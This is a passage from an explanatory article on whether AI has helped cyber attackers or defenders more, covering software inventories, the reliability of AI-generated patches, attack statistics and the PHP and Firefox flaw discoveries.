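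Organisations must also know what machines and software they have, because they cannot patch a system by a deadline if they have forgotten it exists. Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy at Tufts University, told the Harvard panel that inventories of software are "both really important and really hard". PHP, for example, is often installed as part of another product, such as the publishing system WordPress, so an owner may not realise it is there.

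AI tools could eventually do much of this work, but CSIS reports that their strongest results so far come from controlled tests and pilot projects. It also cites experts who warn that AI-generated code introduces new flaws in more than 10% of cases. If that rate held for patches, a project that accepted 200 of them without careful review might add about 20 new flaws. Large companies will probably adopt these tools first, which would lead attackers to concentrate on everyone else.

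### Has AI helped attackers or defenders more?

Nobody has directly measured the balance between attack and defense. A count of successful attacks leaves out attacks that an earlier patch prevented, and victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI.

Most of the available figures suggest that attackers have the advantage, but they are weak evidence. A 2026 IBM study, cited by the Harvard Gazette, found that attacks on public-facing software had risen by 44% in a year, and that many of them used AI. The study doesn't establish how many would have happened without AI. Verizon's figures show that organisations were getting worse at fixing known flaws in 2025, before Mythos Preview existed, so models that capable can't be the cause. Britain's cybersecurity centre has seen a more recent increase in attacks, since September, but it coincided with the arrival of a free new attack tool as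 well as better models.

Defenders have done better at finding flaws. Researchers using AI turned the PHP bugs into a working exploit and got most of the largest hosts protected before the mass attacks began. Mozilla patched hundreds of flaws in Firefox. Without AI, the PHP bugs might have remained for another decade, or until an attacker with a good model found them.

On this evidence, AI has probably helped attackers more than defenders since the summer of 2026 at organisations that patch slowly, and helped defenders more at the few that can act on a warning within hours. The two groups differ mainly in staff, money and the age of their equipment, which governments can change before they know how capable the next model will be.
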